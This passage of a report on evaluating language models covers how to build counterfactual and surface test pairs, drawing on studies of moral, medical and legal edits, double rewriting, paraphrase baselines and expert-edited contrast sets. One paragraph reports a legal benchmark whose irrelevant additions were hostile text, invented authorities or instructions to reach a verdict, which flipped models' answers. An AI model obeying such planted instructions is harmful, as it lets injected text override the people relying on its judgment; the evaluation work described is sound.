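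Comparing the generator with experts won't reveal a fact that neither raises. Other language models can easily suggest more candidates, because they don't fully agree about relevance either. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), three Google models checked 3,000 retellings of medical cases for added details that could change the diagnosis or treatment. The main judge agreed with a second model 86.8% of the time on whether a retelling contained at least one such detail, but only 78.9% of the time with the model that had written the retellings. Experts still have to judge whether the suggested facts are relevant.

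### Reworded moral scenarios

The clearest measurements of such disagreements come from research on moral judgment. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short scenarios from earlier psychological studies and reworded each by hand, changing few words but much of the meaning. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions ten times.

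The table gives the average ratings for four of the scenarios, before and after the rewording.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off debts before buying things for themselves | ... before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
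| Takes a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Runs on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon to win as about the worst thing a person can do. Its ratings did change when cats were replaced with rats, though less than people's did. Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. GPT-3.5's changed by 0.75, Llama-3.1 70B's by 1.18, and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

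The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. A tester who had seen only the original scenarios would have concluded that the models judged almost exactly as people do.

A tester can use the same numbers to decide which disputed facts to test first. On the prisoner pair, people's ratings fell by 3.95 points and the model's by 0.05, a gap of 3.90. On the trap pair, the gap was only 1.65. A test with room for only one of these pairs should probably use the prisoner pair.

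These results call for caution because the four models are old and Schröder and colleagues chose rewordings that they expected models to miss. The raters were also ordinary people who were not always careful. They gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, so some presumably read it as "across". Experts can misread an edited case in the same way, so it is worth having them recheck any answer that seems odd.

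### Finding the relevant facts in a new case

Schröder and colleagues chose which facts to change, but a model that writes test pairs has to find the relevant facts itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models do this. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify what further information would help. Lay people answered the same questions, and several hundred other people then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one. The first two tasks, listing the features and weighting them, would serve well for the separate lists.

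The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the lay people did, and none did worse. The second used 12 new cases in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the lay people, and the other three models did about as well as them. The estimates imply that raters would prefer Claude's list to a lay person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

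Published cases have usually been tidied up so that nearly everything left in them matters. A model that does well on them may still struggle with a real appeal file, where one line about an address sits among pages of other material. Part of the drop in performance may also come from the published cases having been in the models' training data.

GPT-4o rewrote the new cases and was also one of the three tested models that held level. This could be a small case of the circularity this report is about, although Llama 3.3 held level too. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each case, which made the comparison harder for the models.

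More surprisingly, professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five questions. The raters were lay people and may not have recognised a better answer, but the result still suggests that a tester should have some reason for trusting experts beyond their job title. For late appeals there is a good reason, because the office's rules define what counts.

### Script concordance tests in medicine

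Medicine has had a test of this kind, the script concordance test, for decades. It describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds new information. The test-taker rates how far the new information should shift the judgment, from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) to +2 (much more), with 0 for no change. The score depends on how the answer compares with those of a panel of clinicians.

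This format suits the separate lists because it records direction and size and allows "no change" as an answer. For Ms Adeyemi's first case, the proposal would be to accept the appeal. The experts would give +2 to the news that the notice went to her old address and 0 to the news that she was in hospital, while the generator would give them 0 and +2 respectively.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) built a set of 750 such questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The better models matched or beat the students on several tests but scored below the senior residents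 and attending physicians. All the models scored well below their usual results on multiple-choice medical exams.

The kind of mistake the models made is more useful to a tester than their scores. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, treating new information as important when the clinicians thought it changed little or nothing. A generator that made the same mistake would put too many facts on its list, and its counterfactual pairs would include many that should be surface pairs.

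In the reworded scenarios, the models mostly made the opposite mistake, overlooking changes that people thought important. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why the mistakes differed. One possible reason is that a script concordance question asks what effect a given piece of new information has, which may encourage a model to find one. In the moral scenarios, the model was not told which word had changed. A tester should therefore expect both kinds of mistake, and should question the generator both with and without pointing out the change.

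In the earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, although o1-preview usually does better on medical benchmarks. So a tester cannot assume that the generator with the best benchmark results has the relevance rule closest to the clinicians'. These models are from 2024 and 2025, however, and current ones could score quite differently.

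### Material and immaterial changes in law

Law is closer to the late appeals because much of the relevance rule is written down. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law. Each pair has a label for whether the change should alter which legal articles apply. For example, if a suspect in a bribery case turns himself in, an article on voluntary surrender also applies.

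When an edit should have changed which articles applied, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set for the new version 69% of the time. LexGuard, the researchers' own system, did so 77% of the time. It has GPT-5.2 extract the facts and propose articles, then uses a logic solver to check them against formal versions of the statutes. The improvement suggests some of GPT-5.2's errors come from applying the rules badly. But these scores cover only the edited version, so a wrong answer may mean that the model missed the change or that it already had the original case wrong.

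When the change concerned a suspect's state of mind or role in the crime, LexGuard scored 91 out of 100 on the general provisions, which apply across many offences, but 51 on the articles for specific offences. This gives some idea of where to look for disagreements, but it rests on only 24 cases, so it is at most a reason to write more pairs about state of mind.

Some pairs also change several facts at once. The bribery example adds an intermediary and a benefit as well as the surrender. Such pairs can show whether a model gets the case right, but a tester who wants to know which fact is in dispute needs to change one at a time.

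In the study's tests of changes that should not matter, GPT-5.2 kept its answer only 5.7% of the time, and LexGuard 26%. But the added text was hostile. It cited invented authorities, for example, or instructed the model to reach a certain verdict. The results are evidence that the models are easy to manipulate, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 would change its answer because of a harmless detail, such as a mention of the weather in a letter.

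Law appeals to test designers mainly because many disagreements can be settled by looking something up. If the experts and the generator disagree about whether surrender matters, someone can read the article. But the labels in this dataset depend on the rules used to build the pairs, so a mistake in a rule would affect every pair built with it.

### Details that a model chose as irrelevant

Some evidence does suggest that a generator can be trusted to decide what is irrelevant. The best of it comes from largely the same group as *Discerning What Matters*. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 moral cases and then add irrelevant details to each. In a second edit, GPT-5.4 added features that might matter morally in another case but not in this one. Two experts checked the results and stopped after 30 cases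 because they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

That is encouraging, and the second edit was not easy, but thirty cases is a small sample. Even if the experts had approved all thirty, the true share of bad additions could still be close to 10%, or about 100 of the 1,000 cases.

The study also tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 itself, and the results are more encouraging than those of 2025. The researchers compared the features that a model listed with and without the clutter, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content.

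This test does not replicate the 2025 experiment, because the cases are different and no people answered them. It measures only whether a model's list stays stable, and Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same generic answer every time would pass.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left a similar choice to a model in their study of Reddit dilemmas. For one type of edit, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to change "exactly ONE morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather, the time of day or a minor hobby. They ruled out changes to relationships, intentions and outcomes. They also sensibly left Gemini out of the four models they tested.

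Two reviewers then checked 100 edited dilemmas of all types. Both found that the central conflict had survived in every one. They agreed much less on whether an edit had changed anything it shouldn't have. One reviewer found such changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in 8. Their overall agreement was 75%, which is no better than chance and implies that they both found such changes in only one dilemma.

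An edit can also keep the central conflict and still affect what the verdict should be. In one dilemma about body image, Gemini treated the narrator's height, age and weight as inessential background and removed the sentence that gave them. At least three of the four models then changed their verdict. Many people would think the weight mattered, and the new verdicts may have been reasonable responses to the edit.

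Still, surface edits as a whole changed verdicts no more often than asking the same question again. Most of the details Gemini picked were probably harmless, so there is little reason to have experts approve every edit to details such as the weather.

But picking one irrelevant detail is much easier than deciding which facts in a file are relevant. A generator asked for an irrelevant change to Ms Adeyemi's case can add that it rained on the day she posted her appeal. Every expert would approve that pair, but the tester wouldn't learn that the generator also treats the address as irrelevant without asking about the address. High approval of the details a model picks is therefore good evidence that its surface pairs are usable, but weak evidence that its relevance rule matches the experts'.

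### When the generator may be right

All of this treats the experts' answers as correct, which is becoming harder to assume, at least in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If a system like this disagrees with a panel of physicians about which facts matter, it isn't clear why we should side with the panel.

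Unlike a model that reads a complete case, a system that chooses its own questions and tests needs some idea of which answers would make a difference. MAI-DxO would probably not have done so well with a poor sense of which findings matter in diagnosis.

But a correct diagnosis doesn't show which facts produced it. A system can also be better at identifying a disease and still be worse at judging when a patient's wishes or frailty should change the treatment. And the model that writes the test pairs may be a different one that doesn't work the way MAI-DxO does.

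An earlier 2026 study found a large gap between two such abilities. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, took 21 models step by step through 29 patient cases. Medical Economics reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Those models were mostly weaker than today's, and MAI-DxO's success in cases that start with little information suggests that this gap may be closing. High accuracy is therefore a good reason to take a generator's objections seriously, but not to let it write the labels unchecked.

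How to handle a disagreement depends on what could settle it. If the outcomes of past cases are known, as when a later test confirmed a diagnosis, the tester can check whether the disputed finding was associated with a different result. If that evidence conflicts with the experts' original answer, the tester should follow the evidence.

If the answer depends on a written rule, the experts should reread it. Suppose the generator's output classes the difference between Ms Adeyemi posting her appeal and handing it in as relevant, and cites a clause that dates posted appeals by their postmark. The experts may have forgotten that clause. But if the reason given is that it would be kinder to excuse people who were in hospital, that is an argument for changing the rule. The label stays the same because the test is about the rule the office has now.

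Many disagreements will have neither an outcome nor a clear rule to settle them. For these, a second group of experts could see both answers with the reasons for each, without knowing which came from the model. They should not simply go with the more persuasive reasons, since good prose may win them over. Schröder and colleagues mention earlier work in which people found GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational and trustworthy than human ones. If the second group can't settle the question either, the pair should get something like the "agnostic" label that Demir and colleagues used, and neither answer should count against a model.

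Developers should also avoid training on disputed pairs until somebody has settled the disagreement. If the generator is right about a fact, training on the experts' label would teach the model their mistake.

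## Checking that an edit changes only what it should

After the experts choose which fact a pair should vary, a language model usually writes the edit. Even if the fact is well chosen, the edit may make off-target changes, meaning it alters something besides that fact. For example, a generator told to change the address in a notice from Mill Lane to Dock Street may also correct the spelling, soften the tone, or add that Ms Adeyemi has two small children. If the model under test then changes its decision, the tester can't tell whether the address was the reason.

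### Edits that are too large or too small

A counterfactual edit should be just large enough to change the correct decision. Suppose a tester varies the date Ms Adeyemi's appeal arrived, and her deadline was 31 March. Moving the arrival from 12 May to 4 April is too small a change, because the appeal is still late. Moving it to 4 March changes the decision, but a model that applies the deadline only roughly would pass that pair. Comparing 30 March with 2 April is a much stricter test.

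Measuring how well models judge the size of an edit is normally hard, because nobody can list every rewording of a text and find the smallest one that changes a model's answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using cases simple enough to list in full. One dataset combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 imaginary people. A template turned each combination into text, and seven models predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. With a prediction for every combination, the researchers knew exactly where each model's answer changed, which is its decision boundary. They built similar datasets for house prices and heart disease, with four features each.

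The researchers then asked each model to edit every case so that the model's own prediction would reverse. An edit was valid if the model gave the opposite prediction for the edited case in a new session. The researchers also measured how much larger each edit was than the smallest edit that would have reversed the prediction.

On the income data, 97% of the edits were valid on average, but many were far too large. OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time on all three datasets, but it overshot its boundary by 16% of the data's full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it picked the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four floors, 46% of the time.

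Asking for the smallest possible edit made most edits on the income data too small to reach the boundary, and average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were now close to the boundary (o3 overshot by 2% or less). Across all models and datasets, the models found the exact smallest edit 14.9% of the time with this instruction and 2.9% of the time without it.

The most likely explanation for this is that models are bad at predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its answer, and telling it to do so raised its validity only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the problem, at least for the stronger models, since o3 was right every time when it had to pick the closest of four cases to a given one. Instability doesn't explain it either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50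 rewordings of the question.

The study uses the model's own decision boundary, so an edit counted as valid if it changed the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. A generator that wrongly treats illness as an excuse for a late appeal could add a hospital stay and change its own prediction with a very small edit, without affecting the correct decision. The result is therefore a reason for caution about how generators edit, but Mayne and colleagues' measure of validity can't replace a decision from the experts. A generator given the 28-day rule may also do better, since it can work out the boundary from the rule.

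Edits to realistic cases show the same two faults. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) succeeded. One successful edit doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. One failed edit changed a man with an inflamed bowel to a woman, which didn't change the answer.

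In 57% of the 672 failures, the edit didn't change the model's answer, and in 26% it changed too much of the case. Most of the others restated the desired answer without changing the facts. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly but made a valid edit only 10% of the time, so a generator that decides cases well may still edit them badly. The exact rates are less certain because language models judged whether the changes were plausible, with no check by clinicians. The desired answer was also always the first other option on the list, and for some of those options, no small edit may have been enough.

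The basic check on a test pair is to have the experts decide both versions without seeing the label. If their decision doesn't change as intended, the edit is too small or the label is wrong. To find out whether the edit is too large, the tester can undo parts of it. The Dock Street edit contains three pieces of information: the notice went to Dock Street, Ms Adeyemi had left that address in January, and she had told the office. Without the third piece, the experts might say that the office had used the right address as far as it knew, so this piece has to stay. A piece can go if removing it doesn't change their decision.

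An edit can also be too small if it leaves details elsewhere in the case that contradict it. In another experiment, Purkayastha and colleagues put a fixed patient description before each case. One case then opened with a 45-year-old white man and went on to describe a 25-year-old woman. A generator would make the same mistake if it had the notice sent to Dock Street but kept the words "where she lives". The model under test might then respond to the contradiction instead of the address. A judge model can flag such contradictions.

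### Surface edits that add information

For a surface pair, the edit must not change anything that bears on the decision. A common check is to confirm that the edited version keeps every fact in the original. *Same Illness, Different Voice* shows why this is not enough. The study used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient with money worries, and a patient who speaks in terms of family and tradition.

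All 3,000 retellings passed an automatic check that every original fact was present. Three physicians also read 300 of them and found no fact missing or altered. But most of the retellings in a patient's voice added something clinically relevant, such as a home remedy, which a check for missing facts could not have detected.

The researchers found the additions by having three models compare each retelling with its original. The table gives the percentage of retellings in which each model found at least one addition that could change the diagnosis or treatment.

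| Model doing the audit | Clinician's voice | Money worries | Family and tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.6 | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5 | 94.2 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the generator) | 61.1 | 91.2 | 82.3 |

The generator reported many of its own additions, though one might expect it to overlook them. In the clinician's voice, it flagged far more retellings than the other two models did. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed less with the generator than with Gemini 3.1 Pro. No clinician checked the audits, so we don't know whether the generator caught more real problems or raised more false alarms. All three models are also from Google and may miss the same things.

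Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an addition. In one original case, a shopkeeper accuses a customer of using black magic. In the clinician's version, this becomes "paranoid ideation", which could be a translation into medical language or, on a stricter reading, a new finding.

Contamination of this kind doesn't always distort the result. Twelve models answered 63.5% of the cases correctly when the cases were told in the clinician's voice, but only 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patient voices. The added information didn't explain the gap, which was almost the same in cases where the retellings had added little (9.4 points, compared with 9.6 overall). The researchers could establish this only because they had counted the additions.

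A tester should therefore compare the two versions in both directions, listing what each contains that the other lacks. Suppose the generator changes Ms Adeyemi's excuse to say that she was ill and had been staying with her sister since February. The new version keeps every original fact about the notice, but the added detail makes it unclear whether Mill Lane was still her address.

The models in the study found the differences and also judged which ones mattered. A judge model that shares the generator's rule might flag the illness and leave out the stay with the sister. It would also be safer to have the model list every difference, however trivial, and let the experts mark the ones that matter.

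### Cancelling off-target changes by rewriting twice

Some off-target changes are too small or too numerous to list. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, even when told to change only one attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to cancel such changes without identifying them. The method is meant to measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive.

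Their method has a language model rewrite the text to switch the attribute, then rewrite the result to switch it back. The second rewrite has the original attribute, but it also has the other changes the model tends to make when it rewrites. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original.

To test this, they used film reviews and an attribute that should not affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. Here are the reward model's scores for two reviews.

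| Review | Original | Attribute switched | Switched back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, full of typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The effect of the vowel is the score with it minus the score without it. For the review with typos, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes the vowel appear to lower the score sharply. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both are free of typos. For the other review, using one rewrite gives 0 and using two gives −0.1. Averaged over the two reviews, the estimated effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two.

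In general, let R be the score, let W be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of text y that sets the attribute to w. The estimated effect for each text is

- if y has the attribute: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0));
- if y lacks it: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The final estimate is the average over all texts. Reber and colleagues prove that it is correct on average under two assumptions:

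1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter is as likely to fix typos when it adds the vowel as when it removes it.
2. The score is a sum, with one part for the attribute and the features that rewriting leaves alone, and another for the features that rewriting may alter.

The typo example shows why. Here the score is the sum of a, which depends on the vowel, and b, which depends on typos. With 1 and 0 marking the vowel's presence and absence, the original scores a(1) + b(typos), the first rewrite a(0) + b(clean), and the restored text a(1) + b(clean). The original's score minus the first rewrite's is the effect of the vowel, a(1) − a(0), plus an unwanted b(typos) − b(clean). Using the restored text in place of the original removes the unwanted term, because both texts are then free of typos.

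In the experiment, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The researchers present the two assumptions as conditions under which the method works, and don't claim that they always hold.

For late appeals, the generator would move the notice from Mill Lane to Dock Street and then back. The two rewritten cases would form the pair. The tester could use the log-odds that the model under test accepts the appeal instead of a reward (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of accepting to the probability of rejecting).

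Both assumptions could fail here. If the generator adds a sympathetic phrase whenever it writes about a misdirected notice and deletes it when it restores the address, the phrase changes along with the address, so its effect doesn't cancel. And a typo might matter only in appeals the model already rates as doubtful, and then the effects don't simply add up. The method also corrects an average over many cases, so it can't show that the edit in any single pair changed only what it should.

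Comparing the original with the restored text can still give a useful warning, because the two should contain the same facts. If the model under test reaches different decisions on them, either the generator failed to restore something or the rewriting itself affected the decision.

### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

Even when an edit is clean, the model under test may change its answer after any rewording. *Compared to What?* swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases where it should not matter, and a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence in each case instead changed the same model's answer in 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

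A 70-billion-parameter model was steadier, changing 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so this model probably reacted to gender a little. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the effect would have looked about five times as large.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. For one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), and 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. The Dock Street edit adds ten words to a 35-word case and the hospital edit adds one, so each needs its own paraphrase. Comparing the Dock Street edit with a paraphrase that changes one word would make the address look more influential than it is.

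Each case then has an original, an edited version and a matched paraphrase. The tester counts how often the edit changes the model's answer, does the same for the paraphrase, and subtracts. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers used a bootstrap test:

1. Draw a new sample of cases from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and keep all the results for each case together.
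2. Calculate the difference again for this sample.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often the edit changes no more answers than the paraphrase does.

That last share is the p-value. For the gender swap on the smaller model it was 0.272, far from the usual threshold of 0.05.

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can measure how far they move in each case and compare the edit with the paraphrase using a paired t-test. In the researchers' simulations, this method was much better at detecting real effects than counting changed answers. Probabilities also show the direction of a shift. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in a 32-billion-parameter model, although the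 share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase.

The researchers also reanalysed MedPerturb, a collection of patient cases with edits to gender and style. The original study had reported that models were sensitive to both. The new analysis covered 100 cases, three questions about care, four kinds of edit, two models and five measures of change. Of the 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were on the smaller model and involved "colorful" language, such as exclamations and words like "really", rather than gender.

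Weaker baselines would have led to a different conclusion. Colorful language changed 10 percentage points more of the larger model's answers to one question than an irrelevant sentence at the start of the case did. Compared with a matched paraphrase, the difference was 2 points. Asking the same question repeatedly was also too weak a baseline. Fourteen of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repeated asking did, but 12 of those 14 didn't clearly exceed the paraphrase.

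With only 100 cases, the reanalysis could easily have missed modest effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes real effects harder to detect. Matching also worked poorly for large edits. Where an edit changed more than a fifth of the text, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, and the rest changed too little. Paraphrases that change too little make the edits look more influential by comparison, so the poor matching can't explain the absence of gender effects, though it may have slightly inflated the effect of colorful language. The method can find large effects. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's.

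The baseline is also useful with surface pairs for late appeals. If the hospital stay changes 10% of decisions and its paraphrase also changes 10%, the model is unstable, but there is no sign that it gives weight to the excuse.

### Marks that reveal the kind of pair

Each edit may look fine on its own even if the whole set follows a pattern. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, looked for such patterns in sentence pairs. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B many image captions, and for each caption the models wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false.

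The researchers then trained a small classifier to guess which of the three kinds each sentence was without seeing the caption. This should be nearly impossible, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier was right 72% of the time on sentences people had written for the same task, and 86% to 96% of the time on the models' sentences.

The clues were often crude. GPT-4's false sentences very often described people swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in its training set of about 134,000 pairs, and 92% of its sentences containing "swimming" were false. For all three models, a simple classifier that used only ten telltale words was right more than 60% of the time.

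Using several generators may not remove the clues. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on the other models' sentences than on those written by people. The three models are now old, and Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and didn't filter the output, so a careful developer with a current model might get text with far fewer clues. But the check takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

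A tester can adapt it to see whether the edited text gives away the kind of pair:

1. Collect the edited versions, without the originals, and mark each as counterfactual or surface.
2. Divide them into a training part and a test part, keeping all the edits of the same case together.
3. Train a small classifier to guess the kind of pair, and see how often it is right on the test part. With equal numbers of each kind, chance is 50%.

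If the notice goes to the right address in every original, a wrong address will appear only in the counterfactual edits. The classifier could then succeed by reading the address, which isn't a fault in the writing. To prevent this, half of the originals should have the notice going to an old address. Half of the counterfactual edits will then correct the address and half will make it wrong, while the surface edits keep whatever the original had. The address no longer indicates the kind of pair, so a classifier that still beats chance must be using something else. The tester should balance the other facts in the same way.

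Ms Adeyemi's two pairs would fail this check. The Dock Street version has 45 words and the hospital version has 36, so anyone could tell them apart by length. The tester could lengthen the description of the hospital stay, then rerun the classifier to see whether the change introduced a new clue.

A high score shows that a clue exists, but the model under test may not use it. A score near 50% is evidence against only the patterns this classifier can learn, so it makes sense to try both a simple word-count classifier and a stronger model.

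### Why clean edits don't correct the relevance rule

A clean edit can still have the wrong label. The generator labels the Dock Street edit a surface pair, and that label could be wrong even if the edit is short, free of contradictions and no longer than the other edits.

Rewriting twice would accurately estimate how much the address affects the model under test. For a copy of the generator, the estimate would be close to zero, as we would expect if the wrong label were right, and the paraphrase baseline would confirm it. *Compared to What?* makes explicit that its method measures whether a model is sensitive to a fact, not whether it should be. The classifier that guesses the kind of pair wouldn't catch the wrong label either, because if all the labels were swapped, it would learn the swapped labels and be just as accurate.

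An audit of the differences would list the new address, but someone would still have to say whether it matters. Experts who decide both versions would catch the mistake, even if the edit were badly written, because they apply a different rule for what is relevant.

At best, better editing makes a real test more like the ten-fact file, where every edit was clean and the copy still passed all of the generator's pairs.

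## Pairs edited by experts

Experts can correct a wrong label if they choose which fact to change and decide both versions of the case themselves. The test then doesn't depend on the generator's rule for which facts are relevant, so a model that has copied the rule gets no credit for repeating that rule's mistakes.

Expert editing only works if the experts reach their own view. An expert who sees a model's draft first, or who knows a pair's intended result, may accept the draft or result without judging it independently. Most of the protocol below is meant to prevent this.

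### A protocol for expert pairs

1. Experts read the starting cases and list the facts that would change each decision, and in which direction. They do this before they see any model's list, edits or decisions.
2. One group of experts writes the edits. The same person writes both the counterfactual and the surface edits of a case, so that an editor's style doesn't reveal the kind of pair.
3. A second group decides the cases. Each reader sees only one version of a case and doesn't know whether it is an original, a counterfactual edit or a surface edit.
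4. The tester takes the expected result from the second group's decisions, and keeps and reports the pairs on which that group disagreed.

The tester can still compare the experts' list with the generator's to find the disputed facts, as long as the editors learn only which facts to vary, not what the generator decided. Gardner and colleagues set a similar limit when they proposed contrast sets. They thought it acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to see which kinds were worth the time, but they kept models out of the editing because people who see a model's answers while they edit tend to write cases around that model's quirks.

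The third step matters because a reader who sees both versions will notice the one difference and may assume that it is important.

For the late appeals, suppose the officials list the address on the notice as decisive and the reason for the delay as irrelevant. One of them writes the Dock Street and hospital versions of Ms Adeyemi's case. She also writes a version in which the notice went to Dock Street but Ms Adeyemi had reported her move only by telephone. Three other officials read each version.

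| Version | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane, misread the deadline (original) | 0 | 3 |
| Dock Street, had given the office her new address | 3 | 0 |
| Mill Lane, in hospital | 0 | 3 |
| Dock Street, had only telephoned | 2 | 1 |

The Dock Street edit gives a counterfactual pair, and the hospital edit gives a surface pair. A copy of the generator fails both. The telephone edit is less clear. Most of the readers accept the appeal, but one evidently thinks a telephone call doesn't count as notice of a new address. Unless the rules settle the question, the tester should report this pair separately, with the votes, and not count it against a model.

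These four versions need twelve readers if each person reads only one. A small office may have to let people read a second version some weeks later, and it should report this with the results.

### Contrast sets

In 2020, before the current worry about generated data, Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test cases from ten existing datasets to make contrast sets. The tasks ranged from judging film reviews to parsing sentences. The experts were language researchers who knew the data well and, in most cases, had built the dataset themselves. Gardner and colleagues advised against hiring crowd workers because it is hard to explain to a newcomer exactly what a dataset is supposed to test.

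For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes to write, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours. The film reviews took longer, at about seven minutes each, including checks. The parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each because few sentences could be changed in the right way and still sound natural.

They scored models on consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every case right, including the original. This is stricter than average accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of the originals and 80% of the edits could have a consistency anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

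The table gives results for four of the datasets, each with a model that was among the best at the time. The first two columns use each dataset's usual score, out of 100.

| Task | Original cases | Edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
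| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task illustrates what such sets can uncover. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". The editor changed the phrase to "with great urgency", which modifies "demanded". The parser, which scored above 95% on a standard parsing test, mostly gave the same answer for both versions, so it got one right and the other wrong.

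The edited cases might simply have been harder or more confusing. To check, the researchers who had not written the edits answered cases from four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, much less than most of the models' scores did.

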